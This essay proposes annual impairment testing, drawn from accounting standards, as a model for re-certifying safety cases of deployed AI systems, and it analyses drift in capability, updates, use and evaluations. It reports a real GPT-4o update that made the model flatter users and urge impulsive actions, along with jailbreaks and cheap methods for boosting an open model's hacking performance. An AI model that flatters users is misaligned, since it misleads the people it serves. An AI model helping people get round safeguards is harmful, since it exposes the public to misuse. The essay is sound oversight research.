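# Annual impairment testing as a model for re-certifying the safety case of a deployed AI system

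## What an impairment test compares and what a safety case claims

In an impairment test, a company checks whether an asset is still worth at least the amount recorded in its accounts. If the asset is worth less, the company lowers the recorded amount and reports the difference as a loss. Companies must run this test at least once a year on goodwill, the part of the price paid for a business that they cannot assign to separately identified assets.

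In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue, step by step, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways have written safety cases for decades. Researchers and some AI companies are now adapting them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models.

Both practices rest on a judgement made on a particular date, and the facts can change afterwards. This is a bigger problem for AI than for conventional systems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that once engineers have validated a conventional system against fixed requirements, its safety justification stays largely settled until the next design change or certification cycle. An AI system's capabilities become known only after training, and an outside supplier may update the underlying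 model without telling the organisation that relies on it.

A deployed AI system therefore needs a routine for re-certification, which is a new decision, based on current evidence, that the system may remain in use on stated terms. Impairment testing is a possible model because it is a long-established, compulsory way to revisit a recorded judgement. No published work appears to propose it for this purpose.

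### The accounting comparison

Companies in much of the world follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The standard for impairment is IASB's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), or IAS 36. Its first paragraph gives its purpose, which is to stop companies from recording assets above their recoverable amount. This is an upper limit, so a company whose asset has doubled in value meets the purpose just as well as one whose asset has barely kept its value.

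The carrying amount, or book value, is the value at which an asset stands in the accounts after the company has deducted depreciation and any earlier impairment losses. The recoverable amount takes more explaining. An owner can get money out of an asset by selling it or by continuing to use it, and IAS 36 has a measure for each:

- Fair value is the price the asset would fetch in an orderly sale between market participants at the measurement date. The company subtracts the costs of disposal, such as legal fees and stamp duty.
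- Value in use is the present value of the future cash flows that the owner expects from the asset. Present value allows for the wait and the risk: at a discount rate of 10 per cent, 110 due in a year's time counts as 100 today.

The recoverable amount is the higher of fair value less costs of disposal and value in use. A company that finds either one above the carrying amount does not need to calculate the other. The two can differ widely because fair value depends on what buyers in general would assume, while value in use can include benefits that only the present owner enjoys, such as a tax advantage or a good fit with the owner's other assets. Value in use also depends heavily on managers' forecasts.

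Goodwill has no cash flows of its own, so a company cannot test it alone. The company assigns it to a cash-generating unit (the smallest group of assets with largely independent cash inflows) or to a group of such units, and tests that unit or group as a whole.

Take a unit with a carrying amount of 1,000. If the managers estimate its recoverable amount at 850, the company must write the unit down by 150 and take the loss to profit or loss at once. The unit now stands at 850. If they estimate 1,300 instead, the unit stays at 1,000. Accountants call the extra 300 headroom, and the company may not add it to the carrying amount of the goodwill. As a formula:

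write-down = the larger of zero and (carrying amount − recoverable amount)

American companies apply a different test to goodwill under ASC 350, a section of the US accounting code. The accounting firm KPMG's handbook *Impairment of nonfinancial assets* (2025) reproduces the rule. The company compares the carrying amount of a "reporting unit", usually an operating segment or a component one level below, with the unit's fair value, and does not consider value in use. If the fair value is lower, the company records the difference as a loss, up to the amount of goodwill in the unit, and cannot reverse it later.

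A few more figures for the same unit show how far the two tests can diverge. Suppose that goodwill makes up 100 of the 1,000, that the unit would sell for 800 with disposal costs of 20, and that its value in use is 850. Under IAS 36 the recoverable amount is the higher of 780 and 850, so the loss is again 150. The company first removes the 100 of goodwill and then spreads the remaining 50 over the unit's other assets in proportion to their carrying amounts, with a floor that protects any asset whose own recoverable value is known. Under the US test the shortfall is 200, but the company writes off only 100, because the unit has no more goodwill to lose. (The other assets have their own tests in the US, and this sum assumes that they passed.)

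If the value in use rises to 1,050 and the market price stays the same, the company under IAS 36 reports no loss, while the American company still writes off 100. In a comparison of the two sets of rules, KPMG concludes more generally that the international test may produce a smaller loss than the American one, or none, because it uses value in use whenever that is the higher figure.

The international rules may change. The IASB proposed amendments to the goodwill test in March 2024 and was still deliberating on them in September 2026, according to its project page, *Goodwill and impairment*.

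### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces its adoption in other industries to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following specific rules of product design, and the accidents led people to doubt that this made developers think comprehensively about safety. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the system achieves an acceptable outcome, and the reader assumes the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument.

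Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective states what "safe enough" means. Their sketch for an AI system sets it as a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, it includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and another for additional training, based on a tenth of the computation used for pre-training. These limits work much like an expiry date, since the developer must prepare a new case once these buffers are used up.

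The other two parts are easiest to see in an example. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked one out for cyberattacks. In shortened form it runs like this:

- **Top claim.** The AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
- **Argument.** Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the developer breaks it into specific routes to harm. One route is that the system raises a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Since nobody can test this on a real power grid either, the developer substitutes capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system has to find a hidden string of characters in a practice target.
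- **Evidence.** In those exercises the system did not score above the level set for an apprentice.

The conclusion follows only if some side-claims are also true, such as that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the evaluators drew out everything the system could do. Goemans and colleagues also want the developer to write down "defeaters", or ways the argument might fail. One they list is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks at which the system does badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the more general point that the worst behaviour found in an assessment usually sets only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A low score in the exercises is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

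In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a process for the UK AI Security Institute that separates writing a safety case from accepting it. The writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for faults, and only a case that survives goes to the decision-maker. They say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, but companies have adopted the idea anyway. Google DeepMind (2025) committed to a version in which a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release, and the company continues to review and update it afterward. A yearly test would give commitments like this a fixed date for review.

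Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, think that much of the AI work uses the term "safety case" without the substance. In their field a safety case is a "through-life document", which engineers begin with the design and maintain until the system leaves service. AI safety cases mostly consist of an argument, made at release, that tests found nothing wrong. Nobody certifies an aircraft engine on test results alone. Its safety case draws on careful decisions throughout development, where testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers had already decided. Their criticism supports a routine that makes developers reopen the case, but a yearly test of the finished system cannot recover design decisions that nobody recorded.

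### Inability and safeguards

The cyber example is an inability argument, where the system cannot do the harmful thing even if it or its user tries with every protection switched off. Goemans and colleagues chose this form because it is the simplest and best understood, and they wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on it. They distinguish it from control arguments, where existing safeguards prevent the harm, and trustworthiness arguments, where the system could do the harm but will consistently behave well.

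Arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities has since become harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records that some developers have warned they cannot rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their models. Once a model has such capabilities, the safety case has to rest on explicit measures against misuse, as Google DeepMind researchers pointed out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

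*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is an example of this second kind of case. It assumes that a hypothetical AI assistant would, without safeguards, give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. Its top claim is therefore that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold T. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans and cash rewards for people who report ways around the defences.

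For evidence, a red team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how much time each member spends for each request fulfilled. A quantitative model then estimates how many novices would put in that much effort, and how much risk remains compared with a world without the assistant. As part of the safety case, the developer also promises to keep the safeguards in place and to correct the deployment within a set period after seeing risk rise towards the threshold. Clymer and colleagues use a period of one month, which they call arbitrary.

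The difference matters for re-certification because the two arguments become outdated in different ways. An inability argument fails when a measured ability rises above its limit, whereas an impairment test checks for a fall in value. A safeguards argument fails when protection weakens, perhaps because attackers have found a new technique or the developer has loosened a filter. This is much closer to an asset losing value, so impairment testing is a better model for re-certifying safeguards arguments.

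### A proposed set of correspondences

The table pairs the main elements of the two practices. These pairings are a proposal to be tested and have no backing in the accounting standards or the AI literature.

| Impairment test | Re-certification of a safety case |
|---|---|
| Asset or cash-generating unit | The deployed AI system, with its safeguards, in its stated use |
| Book value (carrying amount) | The baseline: the claims, limits, test results and system configuration on record when the decision-maker accepted the case |
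| Current estimate (recoverable amount) | Current evidence about the same claims, set against the same limits |
| Write-down | A narrower approval, with fewer users, tighter limits or stronger safeguards; at the extreme, withdrawal |
| Auditor | An independent reviewer of the tests and the argument |

Impairment testing is an attractive model because it would require the developer, on a fixed date, to compare current results with a figure already on record. It would also settle the consequences of falling short before anyone has a commercial reason to dispute them.

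The analogy is probably soundest for the auditor. Lee and colleagues already envisage a "validator", run by a government body or an accredited third party, that checks whether a safety case is complete and its evidence authentic. They also envisage a registry that keeps successive versions so that overseers can trace changes between them, which would serve some of the same purposes as a company's books.

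The analogy is weaker in the middle rows. An accountant can subtract 850 from 1,000 because both are sums of money, but a safety case contains many claims in different units, or in none. Goemans and colleagues set a qualitative threshold for acceptable risk because they judged that nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Clymer and colleagues use a number, but it depends in part on a survey of expert judgement. In many cases, then, a failed test would show that the system had crossed a limit but would not reliably measure how far, so the size of the "write-down" would have to come from another source.

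A regulator also should not copy the rule of using the higher of two figures. The rule makes sense for an asset because its owner can choose between selling and keeping it. A developer's and an outsider's assessments of the same risk are not options to choose between, and if they disagree, caution favours the more worrying one.

A regulator adapting the impairment test would also need to reverse its default. An impairment test leaves the recorded amount unchanged unless the new estimate falls below it, whereas in a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, a system is considered unsafe unless the argument for its safety is convincing. If the regulator retained the accounting default, an AI system could keep its approval for another year because the new evidence was too weak to reveal a problem.

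## What changes in an AI system after release

An accountant can calculate a write-down without knowing whether the unit's machines wore out or a competitor took its customers. The cause matters much more in a safety case, because a gain in ability undermines an inability argument, while a weaker filter undermines a safeguards argument.

Drift is any change after release in the system, its use, its surroundings or its tests that alters what the old evidence shows. It can happen in at least five ways:

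- People get more out of the same model through better tools, prompts, fine-tuning or more computing.
- The provider changes the model or its instructions.
- The users, their permissions or their tasks change.
- Conditions outside the system change, for instance when the same capability becomes cheaper.
- Evaluators adopt a stronger test and find an ability that the system had all along.

### More capability from the same model

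Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. After release, people can learn to do more with the model even if its weights stay fixed. They write better prompts, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or build scaffolding, which is software that splits a task into steps and feeds the results back to the model. They can also pay for more computing at run time so that the model works longer on each problem. Users can also fine-tune the model, a short round of extra training that changes the weights in their own version but not in the developer's.

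According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Davidson and colleagues (2023) measured each gain made after pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by the amount of extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a review of 16 methods that generally used less than 1 per cent of the computation used for pre-training. These methods improved systems about as much as five times more pre-training would have.

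The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for additional training, based on a tenth of the pre-training computation. If the developer estimated the likely gain from the amount of computation alone, a user could use far less than that and still gain more than the developer expected.

More recent measurements show large but uneven gains. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models far more tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) than evaluators usually allow. Raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased the average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, by 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points. The gains varied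 widely around both averages, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

Scores on two other tests hardly changed. The score on HealthBench, which uses medical conversations, rose 0.3 points with a computing budget more than 600 times the usual size. The score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, also rose 0.3 points, but its usual budget was already so large that the researchers did not quite double it. A developer therefore cannot apply one general allowance for extra computing to every claim in a safety case.

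Scaffolding also has uneven effects. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers used an AI coding platform to build scaffolding for weaker models. GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 0.488 to 0.750, and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash's rose from 0.761 to 0.871. Nearly all of the stronger model's gain came from one test, and it did worse on tasks it had already handled well. The researchers think scaffolding mainly recovers abilities that a model has but does not use reliably, such as keeping to the required answer format. If so, better scaffolding could particularly undermine inability arguments, because they rest on low scores, which may partly reflect clumsy use of the model. However, the comparison covered only two models and did not test dangerous abilities.

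Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, did test one. They took an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and asked how far an attacker could improve it at capture-the-flag exercises without outside help or a stronger model. The attacker could:

- repeat failed attempts;
- allow more steps in each attempt;
- have the model rewrite its own prompts;
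- train the model on its own successes;
- have the model redesign the workflow around it.

They improved performance on one set of exercises by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline, using the equivalent of eight hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip.

Cyberattacks suit this approach because the attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can keep trying until one does. The result may not carry over fully to real targets, because the exercises came from a competition for high-school students and, as Wei and colleagues point out, a real login page may lock an account after several failures. Still, the cost was so low that a developer should expect somebody to try.

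### Updates by the provider

A provider can change a model already in use, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

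OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, the company thought that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

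Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results, a decision it later called wrong.

The rest happened within a week:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began to roll out the update, and it finished the next day.
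- **Sunday 27 April.** The company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message, to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April.** It began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An evaluator who tested GPT-4o on 23 April and again on 30 April would have found the same version both times and could have recorded no change, even though a different version was in use between those dates. A yearly test would almost certainly miss such a change unless it also covered the record of updates since the previous test.

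More tests would have helped only if they had included one for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but the checks that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. The company has since added sycophancy tests and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it to outsiders in advance. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. Readers of a safety case that identified the system only as "GPT-4o" would have been unsure which version the evidence described.

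### New users, permissions and tasks

A system can become riskier because people trust it with more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this trust among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. (An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running code or sending messages.) By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users automatically approved all actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

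The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew. Anthropic measured turns, each lasting from when the agent starts work to when it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases. Better models alone should have produced a jump at each release, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

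If a safety case for such an agent had relied on a person approving every action, that claim would have become false for a large share of sessions without any change to the model. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be adequate supervision, but it is a different safeguard and needs its own evidence. The interruption rate does not show whether users stepped in before any damage occurred. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

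Anthropic could see much less outside its own product. Other companies build agents on its models through an API, where Anthropic could examine single actions but could not reliably group them into sessions. For example, it could not tell whether an agent's financial trade was real or simulated. Some customers also run several agents together, and a test of one agent may not predict how the group behaves.

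*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools published for agents and separated those that let an agent change something from those that only let it gather information or reason. Tools for taking action rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026, though the data do not show whether agents called the tools after download. Most of these action tools relate to medium-stakes occupations, but tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception.

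The tasks people give a system can change without any new permission. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Sycophancy does more harm in personal advice than in help with a spreadsheet, so the same fault had become more serious.

### Falling prices and other outside conditions

The world around an AI system can change while the system and its users stay the same. Falling prices are the easiest of these changes to measure. The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this price has been falling by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

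The main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75 per cent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. This is a problem for a yearly test, because much of the fall would come before the first one.

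The 13-fold figure is an average. The rate was 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the summary, dates the trend on the five benchmarks to 2023. Earlier estimates vary much more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of about threefold a year on a mathematics competition and another of between 10- and 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. None of Epoch AI's five benchmarks measures a dangerous ability, so the rate for cyberattacks, for example, could be different.

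As computing gets cheaper, more people could afford the longer runs that improve a model's results. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget about 78-fold. If the price of tokens from an equally capable model fell 13-fold each year, the larger budget would cost as much after about 20 months as the smaller one costs today. An attack that only a well-funded group could attempt at release might be affordable for an individual before the second yearly test.

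Falling prices do not always weaken the safety case for a particular system. Epoch AI measures the cheapest model available at each date, which is usually a newer one and may come from a competitor. Clymer and colleagues' safeguards case compares the risk with the assistant to the risk without it. If criminals can get the same help cheaply elsewhere, total risk rises, but the risk this assistant adds may fall. A developer could then pass a test of added risk in a year when the public had become less safe. The safety case should therefore state whether its limit applies to total risk or added risk.

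### Stronger tests

A new test can also reveal an ability that the system already had at release. In that case, the earlier evidence made the system look safer than it was.

A model's score can depend heavily on the rules of the test. Many evaluations let a model submit only one answer. When McFadyen and colleagues allowed repeated submissions, scores rose on all five tests where they tried this, including by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose 14.4 points, although raising the token budget beyond the usual level had made almost no difference. An evaluator who varied only the budget might have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

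On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, compared with 9.3 points when they did not.

These rules are generous because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct. Someone who asks a medical question and cannot recognise the right answer gains little from seeing several. An attacker trying to break into a computer can recognise success, so the rules are closer to reality for cyber risk. In the cyber exercises that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. This data does not show how much higher the scores would go.

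The error can also grow over time. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets and solved harder problems with them. If a developer repeats last year's test with the same rules, the two results are easy to compare, but the test may understate the new model's abilities by more than it did the old one's.

Whether a new method represents a stronger test or a real gain in capability depends on who has it. If attackers have just learned to run a model for longer, the risk has risen since release. If they could always do this and evaluators have only now learned how, the risk already existed at release and the baseline was wrong. The developer may need to impose the same restrictions in both cases, but in the second it should also check which other systems it approved on the same faulty evidence.

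### Data drift and concept drift

Medicine has more experience than most fields of tracking predictive models after release, and its researchers use the word "drift" more narrowly. For a model that uses facts about a patient, *x*, to predict an outcome, *y*, data drift is a change in P(*x*), the distribution of the inputs. This may happen when a hospital begins to see older patients or holds more appointments by telephone. Concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the chance of the outcome given the inputs. For instance, after a new treatment arrives, a test result that used to signal a high risk of death may signal a much lower one. Usage varies, and the review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* counts both changes as data drift.

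In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tracked a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate which patients will enter hospital or die within 90 days. The study covered 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans, with risk scores from 2016 to 2020 and outcomes up to 2021. The researchers kept the model's original formula throughout, so any change in its performance had to come from the patients, their care or the records.

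The researchers concentrated on the tenth of patients with the highest scores. In the first year, 18.3 per cent of this group later entered hospital or died, compared with 14.3 per cent in the last year. They put the increase in false alarms at 18,288. They found no significant change in the scores from 2016 to 2018, and most of the decline came with the COVID-19 pandemic.

The algorithm had barely become worse at finding the veterans who would enter hospital or die. About 48 per cent of them were in the high-risk group in both the first and last years. But the share of all patients who entered hospital or died fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent. The high-risk group always contains a tenth of patients, so it includes more false alarms when fewer patients have these outcomes. Kolla and colleagues also found marked shifts in 19 of the inputs, but removing the inputs they linked to drift and retraining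 the model did not reduce the decline. They did not measure changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, so they could not separate data drift from concept drift.

Overall accuracy stayed stable, as did the AUC (or AUROC), a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. This makes some reassuring results elsewhere less convincing. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports steady AUROC values at two hospitals, but the study used AUROC because that measure does not depend on how common the outcome is. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, the average AUROC of a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 was slightly higher in the six years that followed, at 0.875 compared with 0.860. But its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed, which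 would matter much more to a hospital manager, rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

Such findings have led to proposals for repeated checks of medical AI. Kolla and colleagues call for regular audits for "postmarket recertification", and in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* five radiology societies ask for a re-evaluation at least once a year. Both checks resemble an impairment test because they are meant to detect a loss of performance.

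Neither data drift nor concept drift covers a rise in dangerous capability. Both describe a model that gets more answers wrong on a fixed task. When someone builds better scaffolding for an AI agent, the agent gets better at a task that the developer may never have intended, even if the mix of requests and the correct answers stay the same. A hospital's monitoring system would raise no alarm, because nothing it measures has deteriorated. Monitoring for data drift could still help detect changes in use, such as a sudden rise in questions about breaking into computers, but the developer would need a separate test to find out what the system could now do for the people asking.

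The table compares the five kinds of drift. Its entries are judgements from the cases above, and other systems may differ.

| Kind of drift | Direction | Usual speed | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capability from the same model | Mostly upwards, though scaffolding can make a strong model worse at some tasks | Hours for one determined user; months for a method to spread | Partly on its own service; hardly at all once others hold a copy of the weights |
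| Updates by the provider | Either way | Days | It knows about its own updates but may miss their effects; customers may not hear of them |
| New users, permissions and tasks | Towards more independence and more action in the cases measured | Gradual, over months | Well in its own products; poorly in products that customers build |
| Outside conditions | Capability becomes cheaper; the risk that one system adds can rise or fall | About 13-fold a year for price; sudden in a shock such as a pandemic | It can follow prices, but not what attackers can afford |
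| Stronger tests | Measured capability usually rises; actual capability stays the same | Immediate, once someone runs the test | Only after someone runs the test |

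## Choosing what to test and recording the starting point

A developer can only detect drift by comparing the system with an earlier record of it. Before the first yearly test, the developer therefore has to decide exactly what to test and record the system's condition on the day it was approved. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding what to test, and they can usually take much of the starting record from a purchase.

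### How accountants find the unit

When an asset shows signs of having lost value, a company first tries to estimate the recoverable amount of that asset alone. Often it cannot, because the asset earns nothing by itself. IAS 36 gives the example of a mine's private railway, which could be sold only for scrap and has no income separate from the mine's, so the company has to test the mine as a whole.

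A company draws the boundary of a cash-generating unit by looking only at money coming in from outside. Two shops can be separate units even if they share a warehouse and an advertising budget.

The standard's best-known example is a bus company that runs five routes under a municipal contract. The company can identify the buses and revenue for each route, and one route loses a lot of money. But the contract requires a minimum service on all five, so the company cannot drop the losing route, and the five routes form one cash-generating unit.

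Suppose each of the five routes has a carrying amount of 100. Four have a recoverable amount of 130 each, and the fifth has only 20. The unit as a whole has a carrying amount of 500 and a recoverable amount of 540, so it passes, and the shortfall of 80 on the fifth route never appears in the accounts. This is reasonable for an investor, because the company has to run the fifth route to keep the other four.

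The company must also divide goodwill among the units, or groups of units, that it expects to benefit from the merger, including any that received none of the acquired assets. Each unit or group must be the lowest level at which managers monitor the goodwill, and it cannot be larger than an operating segment, which is one of the main divisions the company uses to report its results.

Two further rules make it harder for a company to draw a unit's boundary so that the unit passes the test. First, the company must count every asset that helps produce the unit's income. If it left out a machine with a carrying amount of 50, the unit's carrying amount would fall by 50 while the forecasts still included the machine's earnings, so a unit that had lost value might pass. Second, the company must keep the same units from year to year unless it can justify a change.

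The second rule has a gap that a regulator of AI should close. A company has to describe and give reasons for a regrouping only if it records or reverses a loss for the unit, so it doesn't have to explain a regrouping that allowed the unit to pass. A developer could likewise pass by merging a product that has problems with one that doesn't. It should therefore have to explain every change of unit, whatever the test result.

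### Losses that a passing unit can hide

IAS 36 also describes a machine that is physically damaged but still works, though less well than before. The company could sell it only for less than its carrying amount. Because the machine generates no income of its own, the company tests the whole production line instead. The line passes, so the company records no loss on the machine despite the damage.

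The IASB adds two qualifications. The company may need to depreciate the machine faster, since it will probably not last as long. And if managers have committed to replacing the machine and selling it soon, its value is roughly what a buyer would pay, so the company must record the loss after all.

A weakened safeguard can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose that a model's training makes it refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests, and that a filter on its outputs catches 90 per cent of the rest. If the two work independently, 1 per cent of harmful requests succeed. The safety case sets the limit at 6 per cent. A new technique then cuts the refusal rate to 50 per cent. The filter still catches 90 per cent of the rest, so 5 per cent of harmful requests succeed, five times as many as before, and the system passes. If the filter's catch rate then falls from 90 to 85 per cent, 7.5 per cent succeed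 and the system fails.

The pass is valid, because developers use several layers so that one can make up for another. But the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and a user who disguises a request in code might get past both at once. The developer should therefore record the fall in the refusal rate even when the system passes. The accounting rule on faster depreciation suggests also bringing the next test forward. By analogy with the second qualification, a developer that has decided to retire a filter should stop counting on it in the safety case.

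The IASB staff paper *Allocating goodwill to CGUs* (2025) describes a related problem with goodwill that accountants call "shielding", in which the headroom of one business masks a loss in another that the company tests with it. (A CGU is a cash-generating unit.) Suppose a company buys a business for 300, of which 100 is goodwill, and combines it with an existing one that has a carrying amount of 500 and a recoverable amount of 800. The combined unit has a carrying amount of 800 and a recoverable amount of 1,100. The acquired business then does badly, and its recoverable amount drops to 120. Tested alone, it would show a loss of 180. But the existing business has headroom of 300 from past gains, so the combined unit's recoverable amount is 920, still above 800, and the company reports no loss.

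Shielding is a more serious fault in a safety case than in a set of accounts. A surplus on one bus route helps to pay for another, but a very low score on biological weapons does nothing to offset a high score on cyberattacks, because an attacker can choose whichever method works. A developer that averages its results would therefore give itself headroom without making anyone safer. Goemans and colleagues include a version of this problem among their defeaters, noting that a total score, within one set of tests or across several, may not reflect everything the system can do.

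The IASB has tried to reduce shielding by pushing the test down to a lower level. It had heard that some companies assign goodwill to whole operating segments by default, on the grounds that their managers do not monitor goodwill as such. In its update on the meeting of December 2025, the IASB (2025) reports tentative decisions to:

- refer to the level at which managers monitor "the business associated with the goodwill", which is something managers actually do;
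- make clear that the operating segment is a ceiling, to which a company turns only after it has looked for the lowest suitable level;
- keep, with some changes of wording, a new paragraph on how to find that level from the financial information that managers regularly use.

All 12 members agreed on the ceiling, and 11 agreed on the other two points.

Goodwill sometimes has to be tested above the lowest level for which figures exist. In the staff paper's example, a company buys five shops in one region. Managers follow each shop's results, but they decide at the regional level how to achieve the benefits of the merger, so the company should test the goodwill at that level.

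Many commenters expected the proposal to have little effect on shielding, and a few companies and accounting firms objected to the cost of extra tests. The IASB's staff replied that the effect would depend on a company's current practice and would be greatest for companies that now use the operating segment by default. In July 2026 another staff paper, *Whether to retain other proposals* (IASB, 2026), recommended finalising the changes to the test even if the board abandoned the new disclosures proposed alongside them. The IASB (2026) decided that month to keep working on the disclosures, and the changes to the test remain tentative.

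### Three possible units for an AI system

An AI developer could draw the boundary in at least three places. The comparison below is a proposal and does not come from the accounting rules.

| Unit | What the developer tests | What a pass can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The model's abilities with safeguards switched off | Weak filters, risky permissions, and abilities that appear only with certain tools |
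| The model with its safeguards and tools | The product as the developer supplies it | A dangerous model behind safeguards that someone may later defeat; customers who use the product in unexpected ways |
| The whole deployment | The product together with its users, their permissions, other agents and human supervision | A weakened part that the others make up for; one bad use among many harmless ones |

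The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, an official text, starts from the first unit, the model. It applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", although it states this limit under a principle of "contextual" risk assessment. The model is a convenient unit because one company controls it and many products depend on it. It is also the natural unit for an inability argument, which has to hold even with every protection switched off.

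Testing the second unit, the model with its safeguards, can make the model look less dangerous than it may prove to be if users find a jailbreak, a way of getting round those safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn against reporting results only for models that already have safeguards in place. A safeguards argument still needs this test, because that argument is about the safeguards. The developer should test the model both with and without safeguards and keep the results separate.

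The third unit is closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to define. Goemans and colleagues say that a real safety case should specify whether the developer is releasing the system in stages or to everyone at once, and whether users reach it through the developer's servers or receive a copy. A developer cannot effectively withdraw a model once people have copies, so the safety case for such a release has to cover risks further into the future. Two deployments of one model may therefore need different limits and arguments, and a pass for one should not count for the other.

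### Agents that behave differently in teams

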